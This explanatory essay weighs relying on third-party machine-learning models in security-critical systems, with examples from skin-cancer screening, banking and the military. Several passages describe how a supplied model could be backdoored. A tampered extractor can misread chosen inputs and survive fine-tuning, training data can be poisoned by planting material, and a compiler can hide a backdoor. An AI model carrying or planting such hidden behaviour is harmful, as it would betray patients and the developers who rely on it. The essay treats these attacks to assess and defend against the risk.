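# Third-Party Machine-Learning Components in Security-Critical Systems: The Case For and Against Relying on Them

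## What third-party machine-learning components are and how they enter critical systems

A third-party machine-learning component is a trained model, or a service that runs one, that one organisation (the supplier) makes and another (the developer) builds into its own system. The developer is responsible for the finished system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), publishing jointly with agencies of seven other countries, defines a model as a structure that turns inputs into outputs according to patterns learned from training data.

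A small company might make software that screens for skin cancer. A family doctor photographs a mole, and the software advises whether a dermatologist should see it. The company owns a few thousand labelled photographs, which is unlikely to be enough to train a good image model. A single institution usually cannot supply the health data needed to train and test one from scratch, as Healthcare Brew (2024) noted when Google announced that it would open its own medical models to developers. So the company accepts the terms of use for Derm Foundation, Google's model for skin images, and downloads it from Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site for downloading models). According to Google's *Derm Foundation model card*, the model takes a photograph 448 pixels square and returns 6,144 numbers. It does not make a diagnosis, so the company has to train a further component to do that, which can be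 very small.

### The extractor and the classifier

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, describe such a system as two functions. A feature extractor *f* turns an input *x* into a list of numbers, the feature vector *v* = *f*(*x*). A classifier *g* turns the vector into a decision, *y* = *g*(*v*). The whole system is therefore

*y* = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the photograph, *f* is Derm Foundation, *v* is the list of 6,144 numbers and *y* is "refer" or "do not refer". The simplest choice for *g* is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. It has 6,145 adjustable parameters. Deep networks of the kind used as *f* often have hundreds of millions, so nearly all the learning in the product took place at the supplier.

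Fine-tuning is further training on the developer's own examples. The developer can adjust only *g* and leave *f* frozen (partial tuning) or adjust both (full tuning). Ji and colleagues doubted that partial tuning was viable. In their system for recognising spoken digits, it left accuracy about 12 percentage points below full tuning, and they dropped it from the rest of their study. Their conclusion holds up less well now, at least in medicine, because suppliers train extractors on much broader material from the field, and developers often find that a small classifier on top is enough. In *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024), Google's researchers fitted logistic regressions and two-layer networks to Derm Foundation's vectors for ten skin-related tasks. *DermFM* did much the same for melanoma and four other conditions. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* (2024) lists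 the practical advantages of this approach: the developer needs only vectors and labels, not the images themselves; cheap hardware is enough; and a clinician who knows a statistics package can do the work. Google's *Frequently asked questions* suggests training the whole network only where a classifier alone falls short.

With a frozen extractor, the developer knows *g* completely, including every weight and training label, and can confirm with a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) that *f* is the file the supplier published. But although anyone can print *f*'s parameters, nobody can tell from them what the 4,012th number in the vector represents. The developer also has no access to *f*'s training images, which the model card describes only by kind: captioned pictures from the public web, remote-consultation images from the United States and Colombia, a skin-cancer collection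 from Australia, and some other public images. Nor can the classifier recover information that the extractor loses. If *f* gives two different lesions the same vector, then *g*(*f*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*x*₂)) for any *g*, so no change to the classifier will distinguish them.

Full tuning can repair such a gap, given enough data, but it leaves the developer knowing less about *f*. Tuning changes the parameters, so the checksum no longer matches and the supplier's published test results are for a different model. The new *f* is no easier to read than the old one. Tuning also starts from the supplier's values, so hidden behaviour can survive it, as it did in the tampered extractors that Ji and colleagues built.

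The need for enough data is a serious constraint. For their own skin-cancer system, Ji and colleagues took the feature extractor from Inception.v3, a network trained on ImageNet's general photographs, and tuned the whole system on 80% of a set of 3,239 biopsy-labelled images in three categories. It classified 77.2% of the remaining images correctly. That figure is less impressive than it looks because 2,088 of the 3,239 images belonged to one category, so always choosing that category would have scored about 64%.

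### Three forms of supply

The screening company has downloaded the model's weights, which are its learned parameters. It can test the model without limit on its own machines, without patient images leaving the building, and it can alter the model as it likes. It cannot inspect how the parameters were produced. Google calls such models open-weight rather than open-source because it publishes the parameters but not all the code that produced them. The company's copy does not change when Google releases a new version. For that reason, Google advises makers of regulated medical products, who need strict control over changes, to host an open-weight model themselves rather than rely on its managed online models.

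A developer could lose the legal right to run a downloaded model while still having full technical control of it. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) allow Google to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that a user has broken the agreement, though they describe no mechanism for doing this to a copy on an offline machine. Google may also end the agreement if it reasonably determines that a health regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy of the model, including any model derived from it.

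A model that the developer reaches over the internet stays on the supplier's servers. The developer sends an input and receives an output, and can inspect nothing else. The supplier can change or retire the model within the terms of the contract, and the developer's software may keep calling the same address with no sign that a different model is in use. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that the buyer of such a service has little oversight of the training data, the behaviour of the outputs and the infrastructure behind them. Control depends on whose machine the model runs on and who may replace the file, however, so a developer can keep control of a model that has a web address. For example, Derm Foundation can also run as a web service that takes an image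 and returns a vector, as Google's *Derm Foundation serving API* describes, and a developer who runs that service on its own server still holds the weights.

The hospital that buys the finished screening software is one step further removed, because the model is now part of a product. The hospital can test the product as a whole, but normally only the vendor can open it or change what is inside, and an update may replace the model. The vendor can end support, and so can the vendor's own supplier, though the hospital is less likely to notice that. Google's terms require the screening company to pass on a copy of the agreement to anyone who receives the model, so in this case the hospital should at least learn that the model is there. Buyers cannot count on this in general. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, and 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their AI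 supply chain. The sample is tiny, but the respondents were participants in a workshop on this subject and probably knew more than most.

Components can also enter a system after it is first built, and Ji and colleagues point to maintenance as one way this happens. Suppliers retrain their models as new data come in. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors for language software, exists in several versions, each trained on a larger body of text. A developer who would otherwise have to retrain the whole system is tempted to swap in the new version without much inspection. Some models come nested inside other models. Staff also adopt unapproved tools, which Plexal and GCSCC count among the blind spots because such tools can end up in critical workflows.

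### Why a model is not an ordinary library

Software developers have always built on other people's code, and loading a model looks much the same as loading a library. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two short commands fetch a multilingual language model and the tool that prepares text for it. But a library's behaviour is set out in source code that people wrote and others can read line by line, whereas a model's behaviour comes from parameters that an optimisation procedure derives from data. No document specifies what the model should do with a given photograph. The closest substitute is the model card, which gives average test results and general warnings. Derm Foundation's card, for example, includes a warning that the model may not generalise well to countries and patients outside its training data.

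This makes a model update harder to check than a library update. A developer can compare a library's old and new code to see which functions changed. Yasmin and colleagues warn that retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways nobody predicted and introduce subtle errors. Of the 401 open-source projects they examined, only 21.2% documented their models anywhere outside the code, and few specified which version of a model they used. These were popular public projects, not hospital systems. Regulated developers presumably keep better records, though they hire from a field where these habits are common.

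The usual tools for examining third-party code also work poorly on neural networks. Dynamic taint analysis, for example, marks data from a suspicious source and follows the mark through the program to see what the data affects. In a neural network, every input number influences nearly every later number, so the tool may mark everything, as Ji and colleagues note.

The most awkward difference is that a small change in the parameters can alter one answer and leave the others alone. If each photograph is a point in a space of 6,144 dimensions, the classifier's boundary separates the points marked "refer" from those marked "do not refer". A slight adjustment to *f* can push one point across the boundary while the rest hardly move. This is possible because large networks can memorise entire training sets, exceptions included, and because different inputs depend on different features. When Ji and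 colleagues picked out the 64 most important features for each of ten inputs to a speech system, the ten lists tended not to overlap, so someone could disturb the features behind one answer without touching those behind another. Ordinary software can also hide an exception for one patient, but it does so as a condition in the code, which a reviewer can in principle find and read. In a model, the exception is a small shift spread over many numbers, none of which looks wrong.

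### Security-critical systems and the dilemma

How much this matters depends on what the system does. Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, worry about "security-critical" uses and explain the term with examples from healthcare, finance and law. A workable definition of a security-critical system is one whose failure or subversion can cause serious harm, as with a diagnostic device, a payment system or a power-grid controller. Engineers more often talk about safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or damage their surroundings, whatever the cause. The two categories overlap heavily but are not identical. A payment network is security-critical, since a thief may subvert it and a breakdown may leave people without money, but it is hardly safety-critical. The skin-cancer screener is both, because a missed melanoma does the same damage whether the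 model was weak on that kind of skin or somebody arranged for it to fail.

Zhang and colleagues described a dilemma in 2017, and Ji and colleagues repeated it a year later in nearly the same words. As machine-learning systems grow more complex, building them from other people's models becomes "not only tempting but also necessary", yet those models may undermine the safety of systems in security-critical fields.

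Both papers support the first half of that claim with counts of public software projects that reuse well-known models. Such counts show that developers are tempted to reuse these models, not that they have no choice. The second half applies beyond sabotage, which is the subject of both papers and which they demonstrate on medical systems among others. A developer who cannot read a component cannot rule out an honest mistake in it either.

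There are three main views on whether critical systems should rely on third-party models. Some people argue for building on them because most developers could not make anything as good, and a worse in-house model would also harm people. Others would keep them out of critical functions until someone can show what they will do. A third group would use them with safeguards that do not depend on the model, so that a wrong output cannot do serious harm by itself.

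## The case for building on external models

People who favour building on external models compare them with what the developer would otherwise use. No flawless model is available, so the skin-cancer screening company can build on Google's Derm Foundation, train a weaker model on its own few thousand photographs, or leave family doctors to judge moles unaided. Suppose, with invented figures, that its software would see 20,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have a melanoma. If a product built on Derm Foundation would catch 90% of those cancers and one built on the company's own model 85%, the in-house product would miss ten more melanomas every year, even without an attack. A developer who rejects the external model because of what it might conceal has to weigh that risk against the additional missed cancers.

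### Why developers struggle to keep up alone

The economic argument for external models is that adapting one takes much less data, computing power and expertise than building one. Few organisations have enough of these to build a capable model, yet they are giving software a growing number of jobs that each need one. A developer who insists on building everything will therefore do fewer things, or do them worse.

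Few banks could staff a research team for each of their AI uses. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a median of 39 uses at large British banks and 49 at large international banks. Firms across the survey expected their median number of uses to rise from nine to 21 within three years. The survey was the third of four on AI that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate the sector, have run since 2019.

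The models have also become harder to make. In 2024, foundation models (large pre-trained models meant to serve many tasks) accounted for 17% of reported uses. By 2026, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. The two categories differ, so these figures don't show that the share tripled, but the use of such models has clearly grown.

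Firms also report a shortage of talent, which in 2024 they ranked second among non-regulatory constraints, behind the safety, security and robustness of the models. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) lists a bottleneck in AI skills among the possible reasons why risk departments at banks and insurers were slow to approve new systems. Computing power and expertise are concentrated in a small number of suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members saw this as a danger, since firms might struggle to respond if a widely used service broke down. This concentration is also a large part of the reason firms use those suppliers.

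In medicine, labelled data is often the scarcest resource, and reusing a pretrained model can make up for much of the shortage. Ji and colleagues had only about 2,600 labelled images for tuning their skin-cancer system, but they started from a network already trained on roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Those photographs showed animals, vehicles and household objects, but a network that has learned to detect edges, colours and textures in them can also detect these features in images of moles. Their study was about sabotage, however, and does not show how much of the system's accuracy came from the earlier training.

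Derm Foundation gives a developer a better start, because Google trained it on images of skin. The screening company would still have to fit a small classifier, and even that has more parameters than the company has photographs. The company would therefore have to penalise large weights to stop the classifier from memorising the examples, which is routine in statistics. One extractor can also serve many products, as Google's ten skin tasks suggest. This saves money, because the supplier pays for the expensive training once and each further use costs little.

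### How far reuse has spread

The earliest count comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ji and colleagues found 16,167 projects that had at least ten recorded changes in 2016 and whose introductory files contained terms from a machine-learning glossary. Of these, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five well-known image networks, and 931 used VGG, a network from Oxford University.

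The true rate of reuse was probably higher, since the count left out word vectors such as GloVe and all but five image networks. But the count may also have included projects that copied a network's design and trained it from scratch, which would overstate reuse. Ji and colleagues do not explain whether they excluded such projects.

The financial surveys come closer to critical systems. Third-party products made up 17% of reported AI uses in 2022 and a third in 2024, when 118 firms responded. The Bank of England expected the share to keep rising as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper, which are the economic reasons for using external models. The Bank's fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), put the share at 39%.

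The increase was steeper among the most important systems. Each firm rates the materiality of its own systems, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the third-party share of high-materiality systems rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Together with the overall share of 39%, this implies that a third-party system was almost 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality. In 2024 there was hardly any difference. These firms, at least, no longer buy mainly trivial systems and build the important ones themselves.

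These comparisons need care, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between 2024 and 2026. Those changes may account for some of the apparent growth. The latest survey drew 196 firms, but most of its detailed findings describe only the 105 that answered in full and can't be taken to represent the whole sector. Participation was also voluntary, as Whittaker noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) while the survey was open.

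Ten respondents accounted for 62% of all high-materiality systems, according to Lewis Silkin, so the 53% third-party share depends heavily on those ten. Even if the other firms' 38% all came from third parties, the ten would have to supply the remaining 15 percentage points, so at least 24% of their own high-materiality systems were external. Firms running that many systems presumably have more specialists than most, yet they still buy some of those systems from third parties.

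Adoption shows what firms find worthwhile, but it isn't evidence of safety. Forty percent of respondents rate critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and Wraight reports that the share rises to 63% when they look one to three years ahead. Firms with these concerns may still buy because the benefits outweigh the worry, because they see no alternative, or because much of the harm from a failure would fall on others.

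### A make-or-buy calculation

A worked example shows how much the decision turns on the risk of failure. Say that building a model in-house costs $4 million, that reusing an external one costs $0.5 million including vetting, and that a serious failure costs $200 million. All three figures are illustrative. Write *p* for the chance that the system fails seriously during its working life with the in-house model, and *q* for the same chance with the external model. Counting in millions of dollars, reuse has the lower expected cost when

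0.5 + 200*q* < 4 + 200*p*,

which rearranges to

*q* − *p* < 3.5 / 200 = 0.0175.

Reuse therefore pays unless it raises the chance of a serious failure by more than 1.75 percentage points.

| Chance of failure, in-house (*p*) | Chance of failure, external (*q*) | Expected cost of building | Expected cost of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | $8.0m | $6.5m |
| 2% | 3.75% | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| 2% | 5% | $8.0m | $10.5m |
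| 4% | 3% | $12.0m | $6.5m |

In the last row, the in-house model is more dangerous, so *q* − *p* is negative and reuse is both cheaper and safer. Supporters of reuse think this case is common. A small team with little data can easily produce a model that fails on a kind of patient that was rare in its training data, and nobody outside the team will have tested the model.

No developer can measure *q* − *p* finely enough to know which row applies. Suppose the true chances are 2% and 3.75%, exactly at the break-even point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would need to follow about 1,400 systems of each kind through their working lives. The developer has only one system, which is not yet built. Testing the model on more photographs is of limited help, because it measures how often the model errs on ordinary inputs, and a serious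 failure may come from an unusual input, a careless update or a saboteur.

Developers must therefore rely on judgement, and they have less information about the external model. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms reported deep technical understanding of their own AI systems, and 24% reported the same for third-party ones. But an in-house model can be poor or unsafe even if the firm knows exactly how it works.

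The break-even increase in risk also depends on how much a failure would cost. The saving of $3.5 million justifies an increase of up to 70 percentage points if a failure would cost $5 million, but only 0.175 points if it would cost $2 billion. The purely financial case is thus weakest for the most critical systems, where a few million dollars of development cost is small compared with the possible harm. For a power-grid controller, the argument for reuse has to be that the external model is at least as safe as anything the developer could make.

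A developer's private calculation can also go wrong when others bear part of the loss. If the developer would pay only $20 million of the $200 million, and patients or customers would bear the rest, its own break-even point rises from 1.75 to 17.5 percentage points. It could then make a choice that is sensible for the company but bad for everyone taken together. Measured against the full $200 million, a further $1 million of vetting pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a serious failure by more than half a percentage point, though this calculation doesn't show whether vetting can do that.

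### What many users can find

A popular model has more users than any in-house model can, and some of them look for faults. The screening company might never notice that its own model does badly on photographs from one make of phone. If a hundred companies build on Derm Foundation, one of them probably has customers with that phone and could notice the problem.

A widely used external model also has a statistical advantage. Suppose 170 comparable systems, all built on the same model, had completed their working lives without a serious failure. A developer could then be 95% confident that *q* was below 1.75%. Since *p* cannot be negative, *q* − *p* would also be below the break-even point, even if the developer knew nothing about the in-house alternative. An in-house model used in one product can never build up such a record.

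But that calculation assumes that the 170 systems resemble the new one, that somebody reports the failures, and that they all use the same version of the model. The last condition is easy to meet with a frozen open-weight file, and much harder with an online service or a model that each developer has fully tuned.

A clean record also won't reveal a fault that only a particular input triggers. If someone has altered a model so that it misreads one person's photograph, thousands of other users can test it for years and find nothing. Even in ordinary software, whose source code people can read, flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that were decades old. Having many users makes accidental, recurring weaknesses easier to find, and those may well be the larger danger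 for a medical developer, but it offers much less protection against deliberate tampering.

### Keeping up with attackers

Mythos also strengthened the argument against refusing external models. Its discoveries led major British banks into talks with regulators and national security bodies in April 2026. Banks and attackers can both use a frontier model (one of the most capable available at the time) to find old flaws. If only the attackers do, they will learn about a bank's weaknesses first. The bank would need an external model to keep up, because training its own frontier model would cost far more than it can afford.

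The Bank of England concluded in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that rapid advances in frontier AI had increased the cyber and operational risks to financial stability. In the autumn survey, 80% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years.

On 2 September 2026 the FCA published a review of how firms were using and preparing for these models, and the Bank published a companion article on deploying them for defence. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026), firms reported that the models helped them find and analyse weaknesses more quickly, but that the value they got depended less on the model than on the harness, meaning the tools, data, workflows and controls around it. This supports the case for reuse, because a bank can keep some control without owning the model if it owns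 the harness, connects models from more than one supplier to it and replaces any that disappoint. techUK, a technology trade body, similarly argues that sovereignty for British finance as a whole depends on capability, control and choice rather than on owning the technology. techUK is not neutral, since its members include companies that sell the technology.

The FCA was summarising what firms told it, and neither publication set new rules or measured whether firms that used frontier models suffered fewer successful attacks. Firms must also repair the flaws that these models find. Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the review found frontier AI was exposing weaknesses in how firms manage access, keep track of their dependencies and repair known faults. A bank that already takes months to install repairs may gain little from finding more flaws. The FCA thought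 that firms with sound basic practices, clear accountability and effective oversight were likely to be better placed.

Using a model to inspect a critical system is different from building it into one. When a model scans a bank's payment software, an engineer can check each reported flaw before anyone changes the code. A false alarm wastes the engineer's time, and a missed flaw leaves the bank no worse off if it has kept its other checks. When a model approves the payments themselves, a wrong answer can move money. The argument from cyber defence therefore strongly supports using models for inspection but has little bearing on building them into critical systems. Inspection still carries a risk, because the bank must decide how much sensitive information about its systems to let the model see.

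### Where there is no workable alternative

Zhang and colleagues, and later Ji and colleagues, called reusing external models both tempting and necessary. These claims require different evidence. Reuse is tempting when it is cheaper or better than building a model, but it is necessary only when the developer cannot build an acceptable one at a price the product can support.

By that standard, much of the machine learning in finance does not need an outside supplier. In 2024, gradient boosting was the most common type of model among the surveyed firms, accounting for 32% of uses. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a bank can train such a model on its own transaction records with ordinary computers. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, accounted for 10%. A bank could usually build a workable fraud detector itself,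 though buying one may be sensible because the vendor may have seen fraud at many banks.

Firms in 2024 also seem to have bought from third parties more for convenience than out of necessity. Third-party shares were highest in human resources (65%), risk and compliance (64%), and operations and IT (56%). Many firms have similar needs in these areas, so a vendor can sell the same product to many of them. Risk and compliance was also one of the areas where high-materiality uses were most common.

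For tasks that involve open-ended language, however, it is fair to call external models necessary. A bank that wants software to read customers' letters, answer their questions or search millions of lines of code for subtle flaws needs a model with broad training, and hardly any bank could build one. The growth of generative AI suggests that more of the sector's systems now perform such tasks, although this is partly a result of which tasks firms chose to automate.

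Medicine is an intermediate case. Aidoc, which makes software for analysing medical scans, developed its own foundation model, CARE1, and builds devices on it. A hospital that buys one of these devices still depends on Aidoc, but Aidoc knows what went into the model's training and decides when the model changes. With a device built on Derm Foundation, the hospital also depends on a second supplier, because the device's maker got the model from another company and has neither that knowledge nor that control. The number of medical devices that contain a foundation model would therefore be a poor measure of how many makers rely on another company's model, because it would include both Aidoc's products and the skin-cancer screener.

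CARE1 also shows that a specialist company can make a foundation model for medicine. A small firm with a few thousand photographs could not do this alone, although several such firms or a group of hospitals might if they pooled their data. On its own, the screening company may well need an external extractor to make a product good enough to sell. The extractor is necessary only once someone has decided that software should do part of the job, because a family doctor can still refer a patient without it.

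## The case for keeping opaque external models out of critical functions

A developer who cannot make a good enough model can also do without one. People who favour this for critical functions accept that external models are often accurate. But if a component could cause serious harm, they object to relying on it when nobody can read it or trace how its supplier made it. Critics of courtroom algorithms, researchers on military AI and engineers who certify safety equipment have reached this view through different arguments.

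### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment should come from models that people can understand. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Her objection therefore also covers neural networks trained in-house, though a bought model is more likely to be both complicated and secret.

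Some developers try to explain an opaque model with a second model. Rudin argues that the explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, the developer would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that police will arrest someone again after release. It needs more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS derived from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

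CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

The constant *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which introduced CORELS, set *λ* to 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the training error by at least half a percentage point. Over ten rounds of testing on unseen cases, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. With standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 points, that difference is too small to separate them.

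The short rule list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The rule list needs only three entries (age, sex and prior offences), which lowers the chance to about 3%.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. As Rudin points out, experts designed it without machine learning, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy by paying for a secret tool, but not that three rules can match a modern neural network. Both methods were also wrong about a third of the time, and simple models can more easily match complex ones when no model can predict well from the data.

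Rudin has better evidence from infrastructure and finance. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, then retraining on corrected data. In a 2018 contest run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize with a readable model instead, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and black-box models.

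She also argues that such results are to be expected, because many different models can usually fit a finite set of data about equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. Finding that model can take a lot of computing and expertise. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the shortest models took significantly longer to train.

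### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Most later comparisons involve additive models, which compute

score = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *x* is one fact about the case, such as income or age, and each *f* is a curve the algorithm fits to the data. A loan officer can plot every curve and see exactly how much a given debt adds to an applicant's risk. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables.

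That conclusion is consistent with higher error on average, and a larger benchmark shows it. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for *TabArena* and kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks. *TabAbax* (2026) lists results for 99 methods on the 38 of these that involve classification. On average, the best method for each dataset had 16.4% less error than a tuned Explainable Boosting Machine, a well-known additive model, and 38.7% less than a tuned linear model.

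For tasks with two classes, the benchmark scores models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If error means one minus AUC, an additive model with an AUC of 0.90 would trail a best model with an AUC of about 0.916. The comparison is also harsh, because the best model for each dataset is chosen after the results are known. TabM, an opaque neural network, trailed the best models by 11.6% with its default settings. Even so, a gap of this size could matter to a hospital that screens thousands of patients.

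TabArena does not test the process that Rudin thinks matters most, in which people read a model, find a mistake in the records and try again. Erickson and colleagues ruled this out by using each dataset as it stood, without constructing better inputs from it. They also left out data that change over time, so the benchmark cannot show which kind of model would hold up better in a critical system that may run for years while its patients or customers change.

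Reviews of medical prediction differ on whether machine learning performs better. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a clot removed. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers leaks after stomach-cancer surgery, machine learning scored higher, at 0.846 to 0.775, but the higher figure comes from only two studies and the review calls the result exploratory. The wide range among the machine-learning models for stroke may worry a hospital more than either average, since the hospital would be buying one model.

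A simple form also does not guarantee that people will understand a model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy problems in which readable models were not inherently more explainable.

Until recently, developers working with tabular data had little reason to use an external model, because gradient-boosted trees trained on their own records performed as well as any alternative. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a supplier's technical report, pre-trained models have now overtaken these trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Erickson and colleagues also found pre-trained models ahead on small datasets, though two members of that team helped create TabPFN. These models are opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which looks for structure inside them, describes the understanding of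 how they reach a prediction as very limited. Developers must therefore now choose between an accurate external model and an interpretable one of their own on the kind of data where Rudin's case is strongest.

### Images and language

Readable models help much less when the input is a photograph or a letter. Rudin's claim of equal accuracy applies to data whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. The skin-cancer screening company could choose a readable classifier, but its inputs would still come from Derm Foundation, which is opaque.

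Rudin describes a partial remedy, a network that classifies a new photograph by comparing its parts with parts of the training photographs and adding up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A neural network still calculates the similarities, though, so a dermatologist could see which patches of skin it had treated as alike but not why.

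No readable model comes close to replacing a large language model for open-ended language tasks. A bank that requires a readable model for these tasks must leave them to its staff or use much simpler software.

Rudin would answer that an opaque image model can also hide serious errors. She cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images. The word describes the x-ray machine, not the patient's lungs, so the network could fail at a hospital with different equipment. This is a good reason to distrust a high test score, but it does not show that an interpretable model can read x-rays equally well.

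### Untraceable data and labour

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) focuses more on where a model came from than on whether people can interpret it. It covers military intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which companies have begun to adapt commercial foundation models.

1. A commercial foundation model learns from vast collections of web data and from the ratings of human workers. The buyer can trace neither.
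2. People who influence the data or the ratings can change how the model behaves. An attacker can, for example, plant material where a company will collect it for training.
3. Military and safety-critical systems require traceability, meaning a record of everything that went into their development. Without it, engineers cannot guarantee that nobody compromised a stage of the work.
4. The buyer cannot restore this guarantee with fine-tuning or filters, because attackers keep finding ways around both.
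5. Armed forces may therefore need to keep commercial foundation models out of military systems.

If the military version derives from a model on public sale, an adversary can also study the original. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that attackers can extract training data from a model's answers alone. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

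The obvious alternative is a model that a government builds for military use alone. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues want governments to assess whether anyone can build one without commercial sources and whether it would be more accurate. They add that such a model would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract data from it, though people sometimes read the paper as claiming that military-only models would be safe. Their examples of error-prone military AI, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, are not foundation models. Their argument is thus about tampering and leaks, and it gives little reason to expect fewer accidental errors from a purpose-built model.

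### Trusting the tools

A purpose-built model also depends on outsiders. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained the underlying problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns human-readable source code into machine code that a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this trick, so he added a second one that inserts both tricks whenever the compiler compiles a new compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later compiler built from the clean source with the old compiler would still contain them. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from tools they did not make themselves.

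A machine-learning system depends on many such tools. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, lists a framework, a compiler that prepares the model for the hardware, and calculation libraries among the system's layers. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, warn that attacks can spread easily between systems through open-source libraries as well as pre-trained models. A defence ministry that trains its own model will almost certainly use some of the same libraries as other developers, and its data may also come from outside.

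Applied consistently, Thompson's argument rules out almost all software, so it cannot by itself favour the commercial model. The comparison should rest on how much risk each outside input adds. Engineers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one and comparing the results, but the buyer of a model cannot rebuild it without the supplier's data. Sabotage through a compiler is probably also harder, because the attacker must write code in advance that will find and alter the right behaviour in a model that does not yet exist, while someone who plants training examples only has to get them into the data. A purpose-built model with well-documented data therefore removes some important routes for tampering, though others remain.

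### Evidence about how a component was made

Safety engineers ask for traceability in a more formal way. NTNU (2024), a Norwegian technical university, illustrates their approach with a pressure vessel. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller checks whether it is too high, and a valve shuts off the flow if it is. A hazard analysis sets the safety integrity level (SIL) that engineers must meet for this safety function. *AI at work* (2021) explains that IEC 61508, the general international standard for such functions, has four levels based on the severity and probability of harm. For a valve that rarely has to close, fewer than one in 10 attempts to close it may fail at SIL 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

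Unlike a valve, which may fail from wear, software fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and testing alone can rarely show that such mistakes are uncommon enough for the higher levels. The standard therefore also regulates how people specify, write, review and document the software.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) identifies clauses of IEC 61508 that a developer might use for a learned component. An assessor can examine how the supplier developed the component, or the developer can show that it is proven in use. Derm Foundation's model card gives too little detail about the training images to satisfy an assessor, and a record of successful use counts for less once a supplier changes the model.

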